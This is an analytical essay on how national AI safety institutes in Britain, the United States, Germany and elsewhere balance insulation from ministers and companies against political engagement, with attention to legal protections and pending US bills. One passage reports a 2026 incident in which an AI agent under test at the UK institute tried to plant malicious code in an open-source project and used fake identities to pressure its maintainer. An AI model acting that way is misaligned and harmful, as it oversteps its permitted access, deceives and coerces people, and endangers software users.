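# How national AI safety bodies should relate to ministries and industry: technical insulation and political engagement

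## What national AI safety bodies are and whom they depend on

A national AI safety body is a state-backed technical organization that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises its government about them. It usually has no power to compel AI companies. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other countries followed, including Japan, Canada, France, Singapore, India and Australia, and Germany opened an institute in Berlin in August 2026. The European Union gave similar work to its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law.

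Most national AI safety bodies sit inside a ministry or one of its agencies, and most can examine a new model only if the company that built it agrees. The British body, which is the best funded, hires some of its researchers from the companies whose models it tests. Its staff have to maintain working relationships with ministers and companies that may dislike their findings.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

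Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, set the pattern. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023) explained to Parliament why the science ministry wanted one. ChatGPT had caught ministers unprepared, and they gave the institute the mission of minimizing such surprises. The ministry argued that companies tested their own models, but without a common standard, and that outsiders could not check the results. Few private organizations tested the most advanced systems at all, and none could run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require secret information that only governments have. The ministry also argued that a trusted state body could pass on appropriate information between rival developers, since competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell one another.

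The UK institute had three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and carrying information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It would not declare any system "safe" or bear any responsibility for decisions to release one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later compared the British, American and Japanese bodies in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that all three had much the same remit, with work on technical standards added.

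Evaluation is central to these bodies' work. Much of its value comes from pre-deployment access, which lets testers examine a model before the company releases it, while there is still time to fix problems. CAISI, as the American body was then known, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every request. Some testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government may take part.

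This work has its own dangers. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident at the UK institute. An AI agent under test, which had deliberately been given internet access, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into approving it. Nobody was actively monitoring the agent. The institute's own staff discovered what had happened and made it public.

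### Evaluator, adviser, regulator

Evaluation, advice and regulation are easy to confuse. An evaluator measures something, such as how far a beginner gets with a cyberattack when a particular model helps. An adviser uses the measurement to make a recommendation, which a minister or a company may reject. A regulator gives orders that companies are legally required to follow.

The UK institute evaluates and advises. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers pointed out in September 2026 that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. British regulators cannot test a model before release, and no authority can stop the release. If the institute's testers find something alarming, they can only tell the company and ministers.

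In November 2026, a House of Commons committee proposed a remedy, summarized in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks the country accepts, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the result. The proposal is useful even to someone who dislikes it, because it leaves the choice of acceptable risk, which measurements can inform but not settle, to elected politicians.

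In practice the roles overlap, especially in work on standards. An evaluator's guideline is voluntary, but if a regulator adopts the text, companies have to follow it, and its drafters have in effect written part of a rule. IAPS found that the early bodies' work on standards ranged from voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States to European standards that feed into regulation.

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute with a purely non-regulatory mandate, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). For now, though, the institute works inside two authorities that do regulate, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the BSI covers attacks and misuse, while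 the Network Agency covers unintended failures, such as a medical AI that overlooks a tumor on an X-ray. Interest groups want the institute clearly separate from both agencies because they think developers will talk more freely to people who cannot penalize them. The BSI has replied that the institute will do no regulating or market surveillance. That may not reassure developers, since the regulator's own staff form half of the institute's core.

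The main exception is the EU AI Office. In its 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations called the office an outlier because it alone among the bodies studied had regulatory powers from the start. The think tank suspected that a body that enforces the law would find it harder to win the trust of AI companies. That worry is plausible, but the AI Office, unlike the other bodies, also has a legal route from a bad finding to a change in the product.

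### The bodies as they stand in late 2026

The British and American entries are the most certain. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the UK's AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US center belongs to the Commerce Department and has $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It does not yet have a law of its own, but a House committee advanced a bill in June to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

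Information on the other countries is less complete. In late October, the German government still had no concrete long-term plan for its institute's organization, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Australia has copied the voluntary British model, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The hosts and sums below for the EU, Japan, Canada and Singapore come from the 2024 comparison and may have changed. A dash marks missing information. Because of such gaps, there is no separate column for staff.

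| Body | Host | Legal basis | Money and staff | Power over companies | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | No statutory powers | £66m a year; 100+ technical staff | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Cabinet Office; AI Security Institute; ITPro |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | No law of its own; bill advanced in June 2026 | $10m a year; staff — | None; voluntary agreements | ABC News; Roll Call; CAISI |
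| EU: AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | Enforcement duties under the EU AI Act | €46.5m to set up (2024); staff — | Enforces the AI Act | Centre for Future Generations; Wählisch |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency (2024) | — | — | None (2024) | Centre for Future Generations; IAPS |
| Canada: AI safety institute | — | — | C$50m for 2024–2029; staff — | — | Centre for Future Generations |
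| France: National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Four existing organizations | No separate legal entity | — | — | Wählisch |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Info-communications Media Development Authority (2024) | — | S$50m set-up grant (2022); staff — | None (2024) | Centre for Future Generations |
| India: AI safety institute | — | — | — | — | Wählisch |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | — | — | — | None; voluntary model | ITPro |
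| Germany: AISI Deutschland | BSI and Federal Network Agency, for now | National Security Council decision; permanent form open | No long-term plan yet | None | Pralle and colleagues; Bundestag |

Some of these sums are yearly budgets and others are one-off grants, so they can't all be compared directly. Of the two yearly budgets, the British one is about eight times as large as the American one.

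Of the ten, only the AI Office clearly takes its duties from legislation. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties, so that a minister alone cannot abolish or redirect it. Without this footing, changes can come quickly. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Burnham broke up the UK institute's host ministry (the department that houses, funds and answers for a body) on his first day in office. In 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed the US center's name and mission by announcement.

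### Five ties

Ministers and companies can both steer a safety body through five ties. Its staff know about all of them, so a minister or company that dislikes a finding seldom needs to give an order.

Governments influence these bodies most directly by appointing and dismissing their heads. In April 2026 the US center's new director lost the job within days of getting it, according to ABC News. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the post evidently gave its holder little protection. Appointments matter as much. Henry de Zoete, who directs the UK institute, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. That background probably helps him get a hearing in Downing Street but also makes him less likely to challenge it.

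Funding affects these bodies more slowly, and how long it is guaranteed matters as well as the amount. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations contrasted British funding commitments that ran to 2030 with American funding that Congress granted one year at a time. A director with an annual budget has to consider each year who will vote on it, and they may be legislators with no connection to the host ministry.

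Another issue is who controls what these bodies publish. The US center has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that otherwise praises the UK institute highly, says the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a report could be used as instructions for an attack. But Wählisch points out that if the testers stay silent, a company can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

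Companies' strongest influence over safety bodies comes from controlling access to models. Where no law requires a developer to share its models, testers who criticize one too loudly may be refused access to the next. Ministers can also influence the terms of access, as the commerce secretary has in the United States. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it added that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives.

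Finally, national AI safety bodies depend on others for staff and advice. People who understand frontier models mostly learned about them at the companies that build them. The UK institute's vice-chair once led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. Many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint, which suggests commitment but also means they could usually earn more elsewhere. Ministers can also drive talented staff away without meaning to. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize departments at random. Bodies with few staff also rely on outside experts, such as the scientific panel that assists the EU AI Office.

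### Independence on paper and in practice

A safety body can be well protected from ministers and still depend on companies. Suppose the parliament of a mid-sized country founds an AI testing office by law. Its director serves for six years, and only a court can remove her. The budget is fixed for five years, and the office must publish every evaluation within 60 days, so ministers have little power over it. But parliament could not agree on a right of access to models, so the office gets them from three foreign companies under agreements that either side can end with a month's notice. Its testers then find that a new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital network. The company asks the director to call the result preliminary, and mentions that it has not decided which governments will get early access to its next model. She is free to refuse, but she knows that without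 models her office will soon have nothing to publish.

Formal independence is the protection written into a body's law or charter, such as fixed terms and a right to publish. Actual independence is how far the body decides and speaks without direction in practice. The invented office has a great deal of formal independence, but its actual independence depends on three companies' willingness to keep cooperating. A body with no legal protection, on the other hand, may work freely for years because ministers find it useful and leave it alone. The UK institute's openness about its runaway agent is a small sign of that kind of freedom, though it is easier for a body to admit its own mishap than to contradict a minister.

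A body's actual independence can also change while the organization chart stays the same. The US center is still part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press in autumn 2026 that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carries an October report of a plan to transfer three senior officials there.

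Capture is the pull of a public body toward the interests of the firms it oversees, through money, information, staff or habits of thought. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. For example, a tester who spent five years at a developer may find that developer's account of a risk the natural one. IAPS recorded the criticism that the early institutes' close and productive relations with industry may have made them less impartial. Mint's columnist is more hopeful, and says the UK institute has no commercial conflict of interest and benefits from its distance from Silicon Valley. That may well be right about money, but the institute could still be captured through information and habits of thought, because most of what it learns about an unreleased model starts with the company.

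A related problem is the dual mandate, in which the same organization must both promote an industry and keep it safe. The US center's 2025 mission comes close to this. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also meant to enhance American innovation, serve as the industry's main contact in government and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In Britain, the two duties are combined one level higher. The institute itself works on risk, but it now belongs to the same office as a new AI Taskforce, whose job, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, includes using AI to boost growth.

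### The problem, and three answers to it

A safety body also gets influence through these ties, so cutting as many as it can would have a drawback. Wählisch warns that even a technically excellent institute will stay on the margins if ministers, regulators and companies are free to ignore it. In late 2026, by contrast, Burnham warned MPs that AI could outpace human oversight, and offered AI companies the UK institute's help in evaluating their models. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* also reports that the institute is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Few research groups get that kind of attention, but a prime minister who builds a diplomatic campaign on an institute's work also has a stake in its later findings.

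People disagree about the American case in the same way. Critics of the White House's new role fear that officials will alter or mute the center's findings to suit the tech industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a body that nobody can influence may be ignored, and officials who do listen to such a body usually have some way to influence it.

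Some people put insulation first, meaning rules and arrangements that stop ministers or companies from steering a body's staff, money, methods or findings. They consider distorted advice worse than ignored advice. Others favor political engagement, meaning close working ties with ministers and their offices for the sake of influence, money and speed. They argue that the field changes monthly, so a finding that reaches decision-makers late is of little use. A third group doubts that any single organization can manage both and would divide the work, for instance among a state evaluator, a regulator with legal powers, an advisory commission (a standing group of mostly outside experts that advises without deciding) and independent verification organizations (private bodies that audit companies' safety claims under a government license or accreditation).

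## The case for protecting the technical body from ministers and companies

Supporters of insulation can make their case even if ministers are honest. A minister might set up a testing body and sincerely promise that it will publish whatever it finds. If the body produces an awkward finding two years later, she has a reason to break that promise, and she may be the only person who decides whether to keep it.

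### The commitment problem

Economists call this a commitment problem. A plan that looks best when someone makes it no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses. But people know that once enough houses stand there, the government will prefer defending them to letting them flood. So people build, and the government pays for the defenses. Each of the government's decisions was sensible at the time, but the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

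In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that if governments are always tempted to allow too much inflation, they should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. He also showed that this dislike should have a limit, because a banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to an economic shock. So even the classic argument for insulation supports only a limited degree of it.

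The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the idea to regulation. Elected governments hold power for a few years and can undo their own decisions, so nobody fully believes their long-term promises. Majone argued that democracies therefore need "non-majoritarian institutions", public bodies that neither voters nor elected politicians directly control. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he distinguished two reasons for delegating. A politician who lacks time or expertise should choose a delegate who shares her aims and monitor their work. If she delegates to make a promise credible, she should choose someone who will not simply do what she wants, and then not interfere. Governments founded the AI safety bodies mainly to get expertise, which may be why so many of them sit inside ministries. Supporters of insulation think the bodies need credibility just as much.

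Suppose a safety body finds that a model the government has just bought for its tax offices leaks private records under a simple attack. Suppose also that suppressing the finding is worth 10 units to the minister now, but harms the public by 2 units a year for ten years through lost trust, or 20 in total. If the minister expects only three more years in office and ignores whatever happens after that, she counts only 6 units of harm against her gain of 10, and suppresses the finding. She would publish it only if she expected to stay for more than five years. With a binding right to publish, the body can release the finding whatever she prefers.

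People also learn to expect suppression, which hurts even ministers who have nothing to hide. Suppose the body tests ten models a year and finds serious flaws in two. If officials soften those two reports until they look clean, the public sees ten clean reports and can't tell which eight are true. Clean reports are then less useful to the makers of the eight sound models and to a minister who wants to reassure people. A far-sighted minister might therefore give up the power to soften reports before any are written.

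The example leaves out a good deal. Findings leak, and if journalists catch a minister hiding one, the minister may lose far more than 2 a year. Some ministers also care what happens after they leave office. But testers who have seen one report disappear may start writing milder drafts, which would make suppression unnecessary.

Supporters of insulation fear distorted advice more than ignored advice. If ministers ignore a sound report, another government, a court or the next minister can still use it, whereas a distorted report misleads all of them.

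### Expertise, and what to leave to politicians

Secure jobs may also make testers better at their work. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty modeled officials who decide whether to master a policy field. Much of what they learn is useful only in that job, so another employer won't pay them for it. Only officials who care about policy have a reason to make the effort, and they do if they expect to keep their posts and have some say in what happens.

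Suppose learning to build a good test for biological risks takes a tester 5 units of effort, and each year that people use her results is worth 2 units to her. If her position is secure for five years, she gets back 10, so the effort is worthwhile. If she instead has an even chance of permanently losing the post each year after the first, she can expect 2 in the first year, 1 in the second, a half in the third, and so on. The total never exceeds 4, so she doesn't learn to build the test.

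The model is awkward for supporters of insulation because the officials who stay and become experts are the ones with strong views. Gailmard and Patty concluded that a legislature cannot expect its officials to be both expert and neutral. A well-protected AI safety body would probably attract people who worry a lot about AI, and critics would be right to point that out. The model also fits AI testing imperfectly, because companies pay very well for knowledge of advanced AI systems, and people with that knowledge may care less about job security than salary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants experts to come to the US center for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center would then borrow expertise from industry temporarily instead of developing it inside government.

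Insulation suits some tasks better than others. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini compared elected politicians with appointed officials. In their model, politicians try to satisfy voters well enough to be reelected, while officials want a reputation for ability. Officials are the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when people are very unsure whether whoever does the job will be able enough. For tasks that mainly redistribute money or burdens, the better choice depends on how society can instruct the official, though politicians would rather keep those tasks either way.

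On this reasoning, testing models is a job for appointed experts, while deciding how much risk to accept is a job for politicians, since some people would get a model's benefits and others might bear its dangers. The Commons committee also proposed leaving that decision to politicians. In similar advice to Germany, Wählisch says that priorities and acceptable risks are political, but that a finding should not depend on whether it suits the ministry.

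It is harder to say who should choose what to test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the UK institute excluded bias and discrimination from its work when it took its present name. A minister is entitled to set that kind of priority. But she could use the same power to keep the institute from testing for a problem she would rather not hear about, and a right to publish would not help, because the institute would have no findings on that problem.

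### Six legal protections

Statutory footing comes first because most of the other protections have to be written into law. By itself it does little for any of the five ties, since a law can set up a body and still let the minister dismiss its director at will. A law could, however, protect the body's access to models by requiring companies to provide it.

A fixed term makes it harder for ministers to influence the director through appointment and dismissal. A six-year term usually outlasts the government that made the appointment, so the director will probably serve under ministers who did not choose her. Fixed terms work better if she cannot serve twice, because a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

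Allowing the director to be removed only for cause protects the same tie. The law lists the permitted grounds, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and a court can check whether they apply. Without this rule, a director could be dismissed before her fixed term ends because she annoyed someone with the power to remove her.

Multi-year funding makes it harder for politicians to use the budget to pressure a technical body, because its director doesn't face a funding vote every year. American law makes such funding difficult to secure. Congress can authorize several years of spending at once, but an authorization doesn't provide the money, which Congress usually appropriates one year at a time.

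The law protects publication better if it requires the director to publish than if it merely permits her to. If publishing is optional, ministers and companies can press her to stay silent. If she must publish within 60 days, she can truthfully tell them that she has no choice. The law needs an exception for details that would help an attacker, but if the minister decides what the exception covers, he or she might call almost any awkward finding sensitive. One way around this is to publish the conclusion, withhold the method, and give the full report to a committee of the legislature.

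Conflict-of-interest rules help prevent companies from influencing the technical body through its staff and the advice it receives. They can bar testers from owning shares in AI companies or working on a former employer's models, and make them wait before joining a developer. But a rule as strict as a ban on everyone who recently worked at a leading developer would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests.

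Most of these protections mainly protect the body from ministers. Only conflict-of-interest rules are aimed mainly at companies, and they don't give the body access to models. A body with all six protections could still depend on a developer's goodwill for that access, like the invented office with its three foreign companies, unless the law also gave it a right to examine models.

### The American bills

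Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the effort to put the US center into law. He told a House hearing early in 2026 that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to start a brand-new agency, MeriTalk reported. Before the center was renamed, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) had urged Congress to make it permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced their own bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

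Obernolte's own bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), went to the U.S. House Science Committee in June, after the White House had removed one director and stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The mid-June text, before any committee changes, contains few of the protections described above.

| Protection | What the June text provides |
| --- | --- |
| Statutory footing | Yes, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); expires after five years |
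| Fixed term for the director | None |
| Removal only for cause | None |
| Multi-year money | Authorizes $20m a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Right to publish | The director may publish evaluations but does not have to |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None of its own |
| Right of access to models | None; voluntary agreements only |

The bill would have stopped the commerce secretary from changing the center's name and mission by announcement, as he did in 2025, but it would not have prevented the dismissal of the director in April 2026. It partly protects publication by leaving the decision to the director, but her superiors could replace her if they disliked her decisions.

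Companies get firmer protection. The center may not publish information a developer has shared without the developer's consent, and no government may use that information to regulate the developer. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. It could also let them veto the most interesting reports, because the text does not make clear whether results from the center's own tests of an unreleased model count as the developer's information. The director would also have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard.

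In some ways the bill does more for political engagement than for insulation. The director would take part in every interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The bill would also require the center to ensure continued American leadership in AI, giving it something close to a dual mandate in law.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* predicts that the law will give the center some shelter from politics and the stability to attract talent. The law does seem likely to protect the center's existence, but the June text offers very little protection for its findings.

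The main argument was over money. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of the usual $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year. According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, and the committee then approved the bill unanimously. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that keeps new bills below a spending ceiling, then $20 million. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay scales, a small number for a body that competes with AI companies for staff.

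The bill would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce Department agency or make it a separate agency within the department. The study would not need to consider other departments. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have privately discussed moving the center to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth.

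Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much larger draft in early June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center would evaluate American and foreign systems, write voluntary guidelines, develop ways to detect AI-generated content, license independent verification organizations and meet with industry twice a year. A body with so many duties can easily neglect the awkward ones. The center would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would still choose the director, and the appointment clause sets no term.

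None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The sponsors had split the draft into 11 bills, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte suggested combining them for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped they would pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse.

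Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), while a Republican stays in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The change in control might help insulate a testing body, since a Congress that distrusts the president has more reason to protect the body from him, though he could veto the legislation.

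### Britain's promise and the advice to Germany

In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to make the UK institute an arm's-length body by law. The government repeated the commitment to give the institute a statutory footing in January 2025, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government wanted to strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with developers, and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

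Rost records that no such law had passed by early 2026. The institute still depended on the ministerial decision that created it, and ministers had changed its name and narrowed its scope within 15 months of its founding. By September 2026 it still had no statutory power.

The broken promise is itself a small commitment problem. Only ministers could realistically get the bill through Parliament, and they would lose freedom of action if it passed. Politicians are more willing to bind their successors than themselves, so a government that expects to lose the next election may be a better sponsor than one that has just won.

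Germany can still decide such things at the start, because the government has not settled its institute's permanent form. Wählisch recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Freedom to publish does not stop a test from being dropped before it produces findings, but if the institute announces its planned tests in advance, people will at least notice when one is dropped without explanation. He does not expect these measures to remove politics from a taxpayer-funded body, and doesn't think Germany should try.

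### An institute outside government

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) makes the most thorough proposal for insulation. It calls for a private research institute, outside government, with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and its own board. Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, but wants the new body to be well away from any capital city. Donors would pay into an endowment and could never take their money back, so they could not withhold funding if they disliked the research.

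If the institute spent 4 or 5 percent of its endowment a year, it would need an endowment of $240 million to $300 million. That is a lot for a think tank, but Meta put a similar amount, $280 million, into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions about online content.

Wallsten bases this design on how other bodies lost their independence. The Commerce Department rewrote the US institute's mission in less than two years. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although it was influential and had money. Groups that depend on industry funding tend to produce advice that everyone can agree on. He also warns that an institute first needs protection from its founders, because they choose its board and mandate.

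The institute would depend on companies for very little because it would not test models, and so would not need the access that only companies can give. Its scholars would study competition between developers, the effects of safety rules and ways to verify agreements, much as the RAND Corporation studied nuclear strategy without building bombs. Wallsten leaves testing to company teams and the existing safety institutes. The institute would gain nearly complete insulation from companies by giving up testing, so it would be a useful addition to a national AI safety body but could not replace one.

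Wallsten also acknowledges the opposite risk, that lasting institutions develop their own interests and become very hard to close. He wants outsiders to review the institute, and he would change or abandon the design if, after five years, its research had not demonstrably informed a single decision.

### What a legislature enacts, it can repeal

One objection to statutory protection is that a legislature can repeal the laws it passes. A British government with a solid majority could create a protected institute in one session and abolish it in the next. In the United States, Congress can also cut an institute's funding without changing the law.

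But the law can work even if it can be repealed. In the example of the tax offices, the minister gained 10 by suppressing the finding and counted a loss of 6, so she came out ahead by 4. If she would lose more than 4 by repealing the right to publish, through parliamentary time, bad headlines and trouble with her own party, she will keep the law. Repeal is also slow, so a body with a duty to publish within 60 days will usually have released the finding before a legislature can change the law.

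This reply works best for single findings. It is weaker against a government that dislikes the whole body and has years to act, and weaker still when the law expires without anyone voting to end it. The House bill's five-year limit would open the center's existence to negotiation on a date that every minister and company would know in advance.

### The president's power to dismiss

The United States presents a more serious legal difficulty. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The Court reasoned that the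 Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. The commission clearly exercises that power, since it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

The case did not concern AI testers, and the majority left some questions open. It noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it pointed to an earlier contrast between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The powers of a center that only tests models and reports the results look more like the second kind. The House bill would explicitly give the center's director no power to regulate or enforce. But the center works inside an executive department, under the commerce secretary, and runs classified tests for national security purposes, so its work would be hard to present as help for Congress.

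Whether Congress can protect the center's director from removal also depends on the director's rank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a department head. Earlier rulings had twice let Congress limit the removal of some of these officers, but it is now unclear how far those rulings still hold. Courts might therefore strike down a clause protecting the director. The risk would be greater if the center also licensed auditors, as the Great American AI Act proposes, because the justices treat the use of legal powers over private companies as executive power. Congress may have to choose between giving the center such powers and protecting its director.

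The central bank is a weak precedent for protecting an AI testing body. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the governors' protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that keeps her in office while her lawsuit continues. On either reading, the justices relied on a long national tradition of central banking, which AI testing lacks.

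The majority in *Slaughter* also objected to insulation in principle, arguing that officials whom the president cannot remove often end up taking direction from Congress instead, and that voters no longer know whom to blame. This is a good argument against insulating regulators, whose mistaken decisions people still have to obey. It is weaker against insulating testers, because a minister who thinks their report is wrong can say so and ignore it.

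Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, minimum attendance for votes on boards with several members, and rules about how an agency must do its work. It adds that the justices have never questioned such general procedural rules. A duty to publish is slightly different because it would apply to only one center, but it has a practical advantage over protecting the director's job. If the president dismissed a director over an awkward finding, the next director would have the same 60 days to publish it. The new director might try to soften the conclusions first, so the law should require publication of the test results themselves.

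## The case for keeping the technical body close to ministers

A duty to publish findings can't make anyone act on them, so people who favor political engagement think a testing body is worth funding when its work changes what people in power decide. That seldom happens unless the testers know which decisions are coming and can reach the people who will make them. Britain designed its institute around this idea.

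### A startup in the government

In April 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The next month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they first discussed what AI could do for the British economy, and then Sunak surprised them by asking about its dangers. He got each of them to agree to let his government examine new models before release, which no law required. A research unit deep inside a ministry would have struggled to bring all three together. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped design the taskforce, told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other but had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

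Ian Hogarth, a tech investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, as the example to follow. Hogarth's team would have the same "delegated authority" so it could make decisions quickly.

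By September the team had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Hogarth called "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report (2023). Its director, Ollie Ilott, had previously led the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street. Three of the first seven members of its advisory board were serving national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Through these people, the testers could reach both the prime minister and the intelligence services.

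Hogarth also wrote that the taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of government. The science ministry's most senior official accounted for its money, the Treasury's usual spending controls applied, and ministers answered to Parliament for it. The founders could move quickly because the prime minister was interested, not because the taskforce was legally independent. Even so, they started far better off than their American counterparts. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a political scientist on loan from Stanford University to the US institute recalls that Congress never authorized or funded the institute, which began with small leftover sums from the Commerce Department's budget.

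When Hogarth arrived, the science ministry employed one researcher on frontier AI, who had three years of experience in the field. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. To hire them, it needed a way around normal civil service recruitment, which requires open competition and takes much longer than hiring at AI companies. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it got one. British law lets the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 the institute explained that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The commission agreed to a trial of "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for defined kinds of job, provided they went through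 several technical and behavioral interviews. The institute reported on how it used these approvals, and the commission checked that it had kept to the conditions and increased the allowance. The commission calls this "earned autonomy" and has since offered it to other organizations.

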